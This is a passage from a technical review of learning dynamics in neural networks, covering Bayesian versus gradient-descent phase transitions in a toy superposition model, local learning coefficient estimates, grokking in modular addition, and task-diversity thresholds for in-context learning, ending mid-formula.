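
### Samples and training steps lead to different transitions

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the formula on a toy model with six features and two hidden dimensions. Each input had exactly one active feature, the limit of very low density. The important solutions are regular polygons, with one corner for each stored feature.

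| Solution | Learning coefficient λ | Loss L |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with a positive bias for the sixth feature | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

In the plain pentagon, the sixth feature's two weights and its bias can vary over a range without affecting the loss. The hexagon fixes all three, and each adds 1/2 to the coefficient.

The two main terms of the formula give a switch from pentagon to hexagon near n = 445. Chen and colleagues added a constant for the prior, which gave large weights a lower probability. Because the hexagon needs larger weights, this moved the predicted switch to 601. When they sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution at various values of n, with ten datasets for each, the hexagon became dominant between 600 and 700. This agrees well with the corrected prediction, but the correction moved the prediction by about a third,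 and the smaller terms of the formula are not well understood. Below about 400 examples, the sampled weights were hard to classify.

Chen and colleagues also trained the network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting near four-sided solutions. The loss stayed flat while the weights were near one polygon, then dropped quickly as they moved to another. Some runs moved between variants of the square, and others went from a square to the pentagon and then to the pentagon with a positive bias. The estimated learning coefficient rose each time the loss dropped.

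They never saw gradient descent go from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon has the higher Bayesian probability with 1,000 examples. Gradient descent does reach the pentagon with a positive bias, even though, by their figures, this solution is never the most probable. It overtakes the plain pentagon only near 1,590 examples, and by then the hexagon is far more probable than both.

The two kinds of transition need not coincide. The Bayesian switch depends on the total probability of two regions, however far apart they are, while gradient descent moves in small steps and can't easily cross a region of high loss between them. Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that whenever training moves from one solution to another, there is some number of examples, n, at which the second overtakes the first in Bayesian probability. For the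 move from square to pentagon, they calculate a switch near n = 380. Their analysis supports the hypothesis for most of the observed transitions. It is inconclusive for two transitions between variants of the square, where the switch would come at small n and the neglected terms matter most.

### Measuring the local learning coefficient

In a large network nobody can calculate λ from its definition, so researchers estimate it by disturbing the trained weights. Starting from weights w*, they run a noisy form of gradient descent called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, with a spring-like penalty that keeps the weights near w*. They average the loss over the settings visited and compute

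estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at w*)

where β controls how strongly the loss restrains the noise. If the loss rises quadratically in k directions and is flat in the rest, the noise raises the average loss by k/(2nβ), and the formula returns k/2, as it should.

The method assumes that w* is a local minimum, which is rarely true in the middle of training. Chen and colleagues got negative estimates for some very degenerate solutions, though the true coefficient is always positive. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) trust the ordering of their estimates more than the values, since nobody knows the true values for a transformer. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the estimator to reinforcement learning and lists open problems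 with how the noisy sampler behaves in singular models.

### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the estimated coefficient through the training of a two-layer, attention-only language model with about three million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where it levelled off, then looked for changes in the model within each stage.

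| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The stage boundaries came from the coefficient alone, so their match with the induction circuit is real evidence that the measure picks up changes in mechanism. Other random seeds gave similar divisions. The heads of the future induction circuit had begun to read from and write to shared directions in the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed it. (A later section covers the use of such measures as advance warning.)

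The coefficient fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the previous-token heads were forming, whereas every transition in the toy model raises it. Hoogland and colleagues say that no current theory of network development explains the fall. They saw longer falls in a small transformer trained on linear regression, where many weights in the normalisation layers shrank to zero. This shrinkage could explain those falls, since weights that no longer affect the output lower the coefficient.

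A single coefficient for the whole model doesn't show which part changed or which data drove the change. Wang and colleagues therefore varied the weights of one attention head at a time and measured the loss on chosen kinds of text. In the same kind of language model, heads with the same function had similarly shaped coefficient curves. Induction heads ended with lower coefficients than the heads that memorise common token sequences. Among second-layer heads, those with higher coefficients tended to have memorised more sequences.

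The two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. When Wang and colleagues disabled that head, the predictions that worsened most involved punctuation and special characters. Repeated syntax and variable names are common in code, so the result fits the idea that the density of a pattern in one part of the data shapes an individual head. They didn't retrain the model with less code, so the result doesn't prove this.

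They also found a second circuit using the refined measure. First-layer heads that had memorised short token sequences lost some of them and began passing information to second-layer heads, one of which matches nested brackets. The measured coupling between the two groups rose after step 8,500. A circuit can therefore form from heads that already do a simpler job.

Newer work measures susceptibilities, which describe how a part of the network would respond to a small change in the training data. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) follows them token by token through the training of the same kind of model. *Patterning* (2026) retrains a three-million-parameter model on altered text, or with different weights on chosen tokens, to shrink or enlarge particular internal structures. In one run designed to stunt a structure tied to spacing, the susceptibilities for spacing tokens changed most.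 Such interventions test cause and effect, which tracking a coefficient through one training run can't do.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the free energy formula to networks that first memorise and later generalise. It derives exact coefficients for shallow networks with quadratic activations and finds that the estimated coefficient tracks the onset of generalisation.

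### Does gradient descent behave like Bayesian sampling?

The free energy formula is a theorem about Bayesian learning. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory does not directly cover stochastic gradient descent, the noisy method used to train real networks. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) goes further, arguing that there is little prior reason to expect gradient descent to favour the degenerate solutions that Bayesian learning favours. The theory describes what happens as the number of examples grows and uses the geometry of the average loss over all possible data, but gradient descent works on the loss for one fixed dataset, which can have a different shape. Some of the mathematics also requires smoother functions than ReLU, and in the toy model the squares lie exactly where the smoothness fails.

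*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) offers a partial reply. It models the late stage of gradient descent as diffusion through a porous material, where degenerate regions affect how easily the weights can move. It finds that, with reasonable training settings, the weights settle locally into a modified version of the Bayesian distribution, limited to the regions training can reach. Experiments on several models and datasets support this.

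How far gradient descent can reach matters a great deal for predicting thresholds, because training may well visit parameter settings near the pentagon in roughly the proportions the theory gives and still never reach the hexagon.

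## Training-set size and delayed generalisation in modular addition

Gradient descent never reached the hexagon in the toy model, but in modular addition it does move from one solution to a better one, often long after the first has fitted every training example. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. There are only p² possible pairs, so researchers can train a network on some and test it on the rest. The network can memorise the answers to the training pairs, but it needs a general method to answer the others. Data density here means the number of distinct training examples, often given as a share of the p² pairs.

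### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the delay and named it grokking. They trained a small transformer on equations in which every number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about a number only from the equations that contained it. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of all equations in the training set. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million steps to reach the same level.

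The delay grows steeply as the training set shrinks. Power and colleagues measured the median time to 99% test accuracy on a harder task, combining permutations of five objects. With 25–30% of the equations in the training set, removing one more percentage point lengthened that time by 40–50%. At this rate, reaching 99% would take five to eight times as long with 25% of the equations as with 30%. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

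### The trigonometric circuit

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer solves modular addition for p = 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs, using the whole training set at every step, so each step was one epoch. Test accuracy rose after about 10,000 epochs.

The network treats addition as rotation around a circle. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. The embedding, which converts each symbol into a vector, supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs using the identity

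cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. Finally, the output layer gives each candidate answer c a score, or logit, proportional to

cos(w(a + b − c))

For the correct answer the angle is a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1.

A single frequency poorly separates the right answer from the wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer too high by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer too high by 8 scores 1.4.

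A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. This is strong evidence that the trained network relies almost entirely on this circuit to compute its answers.

Nanda and colleagues then used two progress measures to look for the circuit in earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the logits, so it measures how well the circuit performs alone. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures the error on the training pairs, which rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

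| Epochs | Phase | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Training loss and excluded loss fall, restricted loss stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall, training and test loss stay flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Test loss drops suddenly, and the sum of squared weights falls sharply |

The circuit therefore grew for about 8,000 epochs before test accuracy jumped. The jump came during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised solution. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, these networks did not grok.

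Both measures require the five frequencies, which the researchers identified from the finished network. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and apply them retroactively. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the transition will happen.

The hidden features can also support generalisation before the output layer uses them well. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, every training answer was correct and the training loss varied by less than 8%, yet test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. They also fitted a separate output layer to the current hidden features, using only the training pairs, and it reached 90% test accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network did. All 20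 runs behaved this way, but they used an unusual update rule. Its steps have a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights keep moving when the loss is flat.

### Why more data favours the generalising circuit

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) compares the efficiency of the two circuits to explain why a network that already answers every training question correctly would change its method, and why extra examples would make it change sooner. The three phases don't explain either point.

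Once an answer is correct, the loss can still fall if the network becomes more confident, which requires larger logits and therefore larger weights. Weight decay penalises large weights. A circuit's efficiency is the size of the logits it produces for a given parameter norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). When two circuits both fit the training data, shifting weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one keeps the logits large with a smaller parameter norm. Gradient descent with weight decay therefore strengthens the efficient circuit and weakens the other.

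This produces grokking only if the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation where each circuit's strength is the product of two trainable numbers, as in the two-weight model above. The simulation reproduced grokking when a tiny starting value made the generalising circuit slow to learn. The generalising circuit never grew when they made it less efficient, and the delay disappeared when both circuits learned equally fast. However, they assumed self-reinforcement in the simulation, and they leave open why generalising circuits develop slowly in real networks.

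Training-set size matters because adding examples makes the memorising circuit less efficient, meaning that it needs a larger weight norm to produce the same logits. This circuit has to store each new answer, while the generalising circuit already produces the right answer for a new example and needs no increase in norm. With very few examples, the memorising circuit should be more efficient. The critical dataset size is the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

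In an invented example, the memorising circuit needs 0.2 units of squared norm per training example to produce a certain logit, and the generalising circuit needs 400 units in total.

| Training examples | Cost of memorising | Cost of generalising |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 400 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 400 |
| 4,000 | 800 | 400 |

Doubling weight decay doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the penalties are still equal at 2,000 examples. The theory therefore predicts that the critical dataset size doesn't depend on the strength of the decay, as long as it is above zero. In the two-weight model, by contrast, the decay strength set the threshold, because the alternative to the circuit was an output of zero, which has no penalty. The crossing here resembles the one between free energies, except that the penalty depends on parameter norm instead of the learning coefficient.

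Varma and colleagues tested the assumption about parameter norm by training some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and others on so much data that the trigonometric circuit accounted for over 95% of the logits' size. The norm needed to produce a given logit rose with the number of examples in the memorising networks but not in the generalising ones. Efficiency varied a lot between random seeds, perhaps because different runs learn different frequencies.

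### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Below the critical size, memorising requires a smaller parameter norm than generalising, so the theory predicts ungrokking, a relapse into memorisation. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all pairs, then continued training them on subsets of various sizes. Test accuracy fell sharply to near zero below a certain subset size. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as predicted, and most of their other arithmetic and permutation tasks gave the same result. Because they only removed examples, new data can't have overwritten the networks' ability to generalise.

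Near the critical size, where neither circuit has a clear advantage, the theory allows a mixture of the two but doesn't require it. The researchers call the resulting delayed rise to intermediate accuracy semi-grokking. To look for it, they trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six of the 200 runs ended in clear semi-grokking, one of them at 83% test accuracy. Many others paused at an intermediate level for millions of epochs. One network with 1,532 examples stayed near 55% for ten million epochs and then reached 100%. They suspect many of the unfinished runs would also have improved with more training.

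Shorter experiments can therefore overestimate the threshold. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports no grokking on modular addition or subtraction with 25% of the data or less, and concludes that generalisation is impossible below that point. Its runs lasted 15,000 to 30,000 epochs. The network trained on 1,532 examples, 12% of all pairs, generalised after about 18 million epochs. At least for p = 113, the 25% figure seems to reflect a long delay rather than a true threshold density.

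The critical dataset size also depends on where training starts. Networks that had first trained on every pair kept about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. On small datasets, the networks that started from the generalising solution also finished with a lower training loss, so gradient descent from random weights had failed to reach a better solution that was available. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification. The theory is better at explaining which circuit can persist during training than which one training will produce.

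### Width and the critical dataset size

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeated the task with p = 113 in transformers of seven widths, where width is the length of the vector kept for each token. They used training sets of 2,000 to 4,000 pairs and ran each combination of width and training-set size with 11 random seeds. A network of width 64 reached nearly perfect test accuracy with 3,000 pairs, while one of width 32 needed 4,000.

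Huang and colleagues base this relationship on their experiments rather than deriving it from circuit efficiency. They also judge each network by its final accuracy, so wider networks may have a lower critical dataset size or may only learn faster.

Very small networks can also generalise because they lack the capacity to memorise all their training pairs. When Huang and colleagues assigned random answers to all the pairs, wider networks memorised more of them. A network of width 8 could not memorise 3,000 training pairs, so it could lower its training loss further only by finding a rule. Some runs found one while training accuracy was still well below 100%, and their parameter norm rose, whereas in grokking it falls.

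Greater width doesn't always improve test accuracy. With 2,600 examples, accuracy first rose with width, fell to zero for widths of 24 to 40, and then rose again. Networks in that range could memorise all their training examples but were too narrow to generalise from so few. With 4,000 examples or more, accuracy rose steadily with width.

Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 addition examples with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples that had random answers. Networks then had to be about 1,570 times larger to generalise on addition than without the subtraction examples. The number of random examples made little difference within that range. Because the random answers follow no rule, the network has to keep its memorising circuit. Huang and colleagues suggest that language models, which must store many facts, may acquire some abilities only at large sizes for the same reason. However, they tested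 this only with arithmetic and reported the best of three runs for each setting.

### Critical data sizes for text classification

In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same kind of threshold in text. They define critical data size as the smallest number of examples with which a model fits its training set and reaches a chosen test accuracy. This criterion tests whether a run succeeds, without checking whether two circuits are equally efficient.

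The modular-addition result agrees reasonably well with the others. With 2,000 examples, the network fitted the training set within 500 steps and generalised at around step 3,500. With 1,500 examples, its test accuracy stayed below 50%. All the estimates below are for p = 113.

| Network | Examples | Share of all pairs | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 32, Huang and colleagues | 4,000 | 31% | Nearly perfect test accuracy |
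| Width 64, Huang and colleagues | 3,000 | 23% | Nearly perfect test accuracy |
| Width 128, Zhu and colleagues | About 2,000 | 16% | Delayed rise to about 100% |
| Width 128, Varma and colleagues | 1,500–2,050 | 12–16% | Partial or full generalisation, sometimes after millions of epochs |
| Width 128 after training on all pairs, Varma and colleagues | 800–1,000 | 6–8% | About 70% test accuracy kept |

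The first three rows fit the idea that wider networks need less data, although the third comes from a different set-up.

Zhu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers from scratch to classify reviews as positive or negative. To delay generalisation, they multiplied the initial weights by ten and used a weight decay of only 0.01. On IMDB film reviews, with about 21,000 training examples, the network fitted the training set early, but its test accuracy stayed at 50% for about 350,000 steps, then jumped to 87%.

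Accuracy changed gradually with the amount of data. On IMDB, it rose smoothly from about 67% with small fractions of the data to about 80% with larger ones. On Yelp reviews, cutting the training set from about 352,000 examples to a tenth of that lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points. On a question-answering task with 6,500 training examples, the shift from slow to fast generalisation was also gradual. The critical data size on such a smooth curve depends on which accuracy the researcher chooses as the target. Reviews can be classified partly from many separate clues, which may be why no single circuit determines whether the model succeeds.

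Model size had the opposite effect on the text task. Zhu and colleagues varied the width from 16 to 256 on ten fractions of the IMDB data. Wider networks needed more data to reach 80% accuracy, and so did deeper ones. They acknowledge that this reverses the usual finding for language models, and attribute it to learning one difficult task with almost no regularisation. The enlarged initial weights may also contribute, since the delay comes largely from the time weight decay takes to shrink them. The direction of the size effect can therefore depend on the task and the training set-up, so the addition result may not hold for other tasks or set-ups.

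### Grokking without weight decay

The efficiency theory relies on weight decay, but the million-step run by Power and colleagues used none. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest, but did not test, that gradient descent itself has a weaker bias towards efficient circuits, which would explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay is reduced but does not always vanish.

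A rival explanation is that generalisation is delayed because hidden features change slowly. When the initial weights are large, tiny changes throughout the network are enough to fit the training data, so the features stay almost as they were at random initialisation. Researchers call this lazy learning. Useful features form only later. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) used the way training and test loss depend on the size of the weights to induce grokking on images, language and molecules and to remove it from arithmetic tasks. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) kept the data, architecture and regularisation fixed and moved networks between ordinary learning and grokking by rescaling the initial weights.

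Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, explain why lazy learning fails on modular addition in particular. The task treats all the numbers alike, and a network with fixed, random features can't exploit that structure. They prove that such a network can't generalise unless its training set contains at least a constant fraction of all pairs, however large p is. They also measured how much the features changed, and found that they barely changed before the network fitted the training data and changed drastically afterwards.

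Weight decay can drive this late change. In Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, the decay keeps the outputs slightly short of their targets even when every training answer is correct. If Λ measures how strongly the network's features support one frequency and λ is the strength of the decay, the shortfall at that frequency is a fraction

2λ/(Λ + 2λ)

of the target. The remaining error acts as a training signal that strengthens the feature. The theory predicts a delay proportional to 1/(learning rate × decay), so halving the decay doubles the wait. A grid of 84 by 90 combinations of learning rate and decay confirmed this for networks with one hidden layer, and a one-block transformer followed the same law. Decay that is too strong keeps the feature below the strength needed to generalise, so the independence from decay that Varma and colleagues found can't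 extend to arbitrarily strong decay.

This theory explains the jump in test accuracy without self-reinforcement. As a feature strengthens, the error shrinks, so the feature's growth slows. Test accuracy still rises suddenly because many test answers change from wrong to right at similar feature strengths. Pracher and colleagues treat the coupling between error and feature growth as constant, which is an approximation for the period after the network has fitted the training data. The theory may therefore miss a slow start in which the parts of the circuit do not yet match.

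Grokking can occur without feature learning. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which have no hidden features to learn. Pracher and colleagues also note that linear models with weight decay can produce the same timing law, so their timing results alone don't prove that feature learning is responsible. The evidence that feature learning is needed is stronger for modular addition. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that models with random, fixed features do not grok modular arithmetic tasks, which agrees with the proof by Mohamadi and colleagues.

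The two explanations are compatible. Slow feature learning explains why the generalising circuit forms late, and efficiency explains why it replaces a solution that already fits the data.

### Calculating how many examples are enough

Mohamadi and colleagues also showed that about p^(5/3) examples are enough when features can change, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This holds for a network with one hidden layer that fits its training data with suitably small weights. The required share of all pairs therefore falls as p grows, whereas with fixed features it does not.

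Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, obtained a smaller number by following the gradient. First the output layer fits the training data using random hidden features. The error that remains then sends a useful signal back to the hidden layer. At this stage each hidden neuron climbs a mathematical landscape whose shape depends on the training examples. With all p² pairs, every peak in the landscape corresponds to one frequency of the trigonometric circuit. Tian proved that these peaks survive with high probability if the training set is a random sample of at least about

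p log p

pairs. With too little data, the landscape can have peaks that correspond to memorising instead. Sheer numbers aren't enough, because if every training pair has the same sum, all the peaks correspond to memorising.

In Tian's account, weight decay matters because it keeps the error from vanishing once the output layer fits the data. With p = 71, networks trained on 40% of the pairs grokked with a small weight decay but not with zero decay. Other conditions, such as small initial weights or a high initial learning rate, can supply this error signal before the fit is complete. Tian's account therefore allows for grokking without weight decay, which the efficiency theory alone does not.

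Tian tested the formula on many values of p, with 20 seeds each, and the share of pairs needed fell roughly as (log p)/p. The formula gives the threshold's growth rate but not the number of examples, because its constant is unknown. For p = 113, p log p is 534 and p^(5/3) is about 2,600, but neither is a forecast of the threshold. A researcher could fix the constant by measuring the threshold at one value of p and then extrapolate. From a threshold of 3,000 examples at p = 113, p log p scaling predicts about 6,900 at p = 226, and p^(5/3) scaling predicts about 9,500. No result described here predicts the threshold for a new task before any network has been trained on it.

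The task can also change the threshold in ways these formulas don't cover. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks with about 12,000 parameters on four arithmetic tasks, each with 10,000 possible inputs. With 7 or 9 possible answers, networks began to generalise when trained on 5–10% of the inputs, but two tasks with 10 possible answers needed 20–40%. The paper attributes the difference to the number of answers, since the order of the tasks was similar with a tenth as many possible inputs. But going from 9 answers to 10 is a small change for such a large effect, and the order was clear only well above the threshold.

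Near the threshold, training settings also affect whether the network generalises. With p = 127 and 20% of the pairs, Tian found that learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to the trigonometric solution, while 0.005 led to memorisation. Memorising and generalising peaks can both exist at that density, and large steps can carry the weights away from the generalising one. Experiments show that learning rate and network width can both move the threshold, but the formula p log p includes neither.

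## The number of training tasks and in-context learning

In modular addition, every training example follows the same rule, so a network that finds the rule has solved the whole task. Other networks train on a collection of tasks with different rules. At test time, they may have to solve a task from outside the collection using only a few worked examples in the input, which requires in-context learning. In this setting, data density means task diversity, the number of distinct tasks or item-label pairs in the training data.

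### A limited set of regression problems

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression. A task is a list w of eight random numbers. Each input sequence gives up to 16 examples of one task. An example is a random vector x and a target y, which is w·x plus noise. The network has to predict each target from the examples before it. The researchers drew M tasks before training and reused them throughout, with new vectors and noise in every sequence.

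They compared the networks with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor has a list of all M training tasks. It weights each task by

e^(−E/2σ²)

where E is the task's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise, and it predicts with the weighted average. Ridge regression has no list and estimates w from the examples alone, assuming only that tasks come from a bell-shaped distribution. No method does better than the memorising predictor on the training tasks, or better than ridge regression on new ones.

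A network that fully minimised its training loss would match the memorising predictor for any number of training tasks. Eight-layer networks matched it up to about 64 training tasks, and they did poorly on new tasks. With more training tasks, they moved gradually towards ridge regression, even though this left their training loss above the minimum.

Raventós and colleagues found a threshold within this gradual shift by training networks on more sequences per task. The extra sequences made the predictions less like ridge regression when there were 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, and more like it when there were 32,768 or more. Larger batches and longer runs gave the same threshold.

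In a smaller model, with four layers and half the width, the threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Below it, networks approached ridge regression, then turned back towards memorisation. Up to 1,024 tasks, the time of this turn was proportional to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks. That law predicts a turn only about twice as late with 4,096 tasks as with 1,024, but networks with more than 1,024 tasks were still approaching ridge regression when training ended, even in runs of two million steps. However, the learning rate fell towards the end of each run, which could have hidden a late turn.

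Adding width or depth to the small model raised its threshold, while adding width to the larger one had no effect. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. To check whether the network was just a memoriser with an imprecise memory, the researchers blurred the memorising predictor's list of tasks and tuned the blur to suit new tasks. The trained network still did better than this predictor.

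### Looking up a label or remembering it

These experiments locate a threshold but don't explain it. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, derived a threshold for a simpler task. Before training, they created K items, each a random vector with a random label of +1 or −1. Each input lists N items with their labels, then repeats one of them without its label, and the network must predict the missing label.

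To label an item, the network can either find the matching item in the list and copy its label, or memorise the labels of all K items in its weights. Tests with new items measure copying, while tests with training items whose match is missing from the list measure memorisation.

With N = 100, a transformer with one attention layer and an MLP memorised when K was well below 10,000 and learned to copy when K was well above it. The pattern that supports copying is equally common in both cases, since every sequence contains a match for its last item. Increasing K only slows memorisation.

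### Coupled growth in the attention head

Nguyen and Reddy reduced the attention head to two numbers. The attention strength β determines how strongly the last item attends to its match, which receives a share

e^β/(e^β + N − 1)

of the attention. The output weight w determines how much the attended labels affect the answer. They assumed that the MLP memorises separately and that the two parts simply add their scores. Near the start of training, gradient descent then gives

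dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N)we^β

Each number speeds up the other's growth, as in the two-weight model, so a plateau again comes before an abrupt rise. The factor 1/N appears because uniform attention gives the matching item only 1/N of the total attention.

The factor c₁ is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label. It starts near 1/2 and falls as the MLP memorises. Once the MLP answers every training question correctly, c₁ is close to zero and both numbers stop growing. Memorisation doesn't damage the attention head, but it removes the error from which the head would have learned. (The other coefficient, c₂, stays between 0 and 1 and matters little early on.)

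In the equations, w also grows slowly when β = 0, at rate c₁/N, which starts the process. Labels in a random list are rarely split evenly, and the target is one of the listed items, so its label is slightly more likely to be the majority label. Copying the majority label is a poor strategy, but it makes w positive, which allows β to grow.

Nguyen and Reddy removed this push by giving every list equal numbers of the two labels. In the equations, β and w then stay at zero if they start there, and some starting values lead to a different solution in which both are negative. In experiments with the full transformer, the threshold was much higher and many runs never learned to copy.

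### A race against memorisation

The wait for the circuit follows from the growth equations. While w is small, the term c₂w is negligible, and dividing one equation by the other gives dβ/dw = w. If w starts at zero and β at β₀, then w = √(2(β − β₀)). Substituting this into the equation for β and integrating shows that the circuit forms when

2∫c₁dt = √(2π)Ne^(−β₀)

The left side acts as a clock that runs at normal speed while the MLP is guessing and slows down as the MLP memorises. If the MLP never memorised, the circuit would form after about 2.5Ne^(−β₀) units of time, or 251 units for N = 100 and β₀ = 0.

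If the MLP memorises quickly enough, the clock approaches a final reading, I_K, however long training continues. In-context learning therefore appears only if

√(2π)Ne^(−β₀) < I_K

This is a real threshold because longer training doesn't give the circuit another chance to form. Unlike the threshold in the two-weight model, it doesn't require weight decay to oppose the circuit.

No existing theory gives I_K, so Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs separately to memorise between 500 and 50,000 items. The final reading grew in proportion to K^0.7. At the threshold K* the two sides of the condition are equal, so K*^0.7 is proportional to N, and

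K* ∝ N^(1/0.7) ≈ N^1.43

Doubling the list's length should multiply the threshold by about 2.7. In the full transformer, the measured exponent was 1.41. This strongly supports the theory, because the 0.7 came from networks with no attention layer.

The constant still has to come from an experiment. If the threshold is 10,000 items at N = 100, the formula predicts about 27,000 at N = 200 and 72,000 at N = 400. The exponent might also differ for another MLP.

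### Why random seeds split into two groups

The required clock time depends exponentially on β₀, which varies with the random seed. Lowering β₀ by 0.1 raises the required time by 11% and that seed's threshold by 15%. As a result, only some seeds satisfy the condition near K*.

Seeds that satisfy the condition usually do so early, because the clock runs fastest at the start. For example, suppose the clock's speed decays exponentially and its final reading is 300.

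| Clock time the seed needs | Training time until the circuit forms |
|---|---|
| 150 | 208 |
| 240 | 483 |
| 270 | 691 |
| 297 | 1,382 |
| 303 | Never |

Nguyen and Reddy trained networks from about 250 random seeds with 9,666 items. Many runs learned to copy early, many had not learned when training stopped at about 450,000 iterations, and few fell in between. Averaging accuracy over seeds would have given an intermediate value that hardly any single network had.

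The same sensitivity makes the wait vary widely between seeds when memorisation is impossible because every step uses new items. The median wait grew in proportion to N, as predicted, but a few seeds took far longer than the rest.

### Losing in-context learning after long training

A network can win the race and later lose the circuit. Nguyen and Reddy wanted to explain a finding by Singh and colleagues (2023) that in-context learning can fade when training continues for long enough. After the circuit has formed, the loss is approximately

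c₃e^(−w) + λw²/2

where λ is the weight decay on w, and c₃ measures how much the MLP still has to memorise. It starts near 1. The factor e^(−w) means that a strong attention head leaves little error for the MLP to learn from, so memorisation becomes very slow, but it doesn't stop.

As c₃ falls, w benefits less from the data while the decay stays the same. The two balance when we^w = c₃/λ. With λ = 0.001, the solutions are as follows.

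| Left to memorise, c₃ | Output weight w |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 |
| 0.1 | 3.39 |
| 0.01 | 1.75 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 |

At w = 5.25, the MLP learns about 190 times more slowly than it would without the attention head. The circuit therefore lasts a long time and then fades when c₃ approaches λ, but only if there is decay on w.

The full transformer lost its general solution when the researchers applied stronger weight decay to the attention layer than to the MLP, and raising the attention layer's decay further made this happen sooner. In modular addition, by contrast, decay on the whole network favours the generalising circuit when that circuit is more efficient. Weight decay can therefore protect or remove a general solution, depending on which parts of the network it affects most.

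### Limited capacity and simplicity as rival explanations

Networks may learn a general method when they run out of room to memorise, but this more obvious explanation can't account for Nguyen and Reddy's threshold near 10,000. Their MLP could memorise 10,000 items almost perfectly, and the clock still had a finite final reading with 50,000. If the MLP couldn't store all K labels, c₁ would never reach zero, so the clock would never stop and in-context learning would eventually appear.

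Very uneven item frequencies can have the same effect as limited capacity. If frequency falls slowly enough with rank, the model keeps making errors on rare items, and those errors continue to drive learning. This would explain why a long tail of rare classes favoured in-context learning in the experiments by Chan and colleagues.

Memorisation also takes a more complicated solution, which may be what delays it. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treat a network's behaviour as a weighted mixture of a memorising and a generalising predictor. After t training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

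γt^(1−α)ΔL − ΔC

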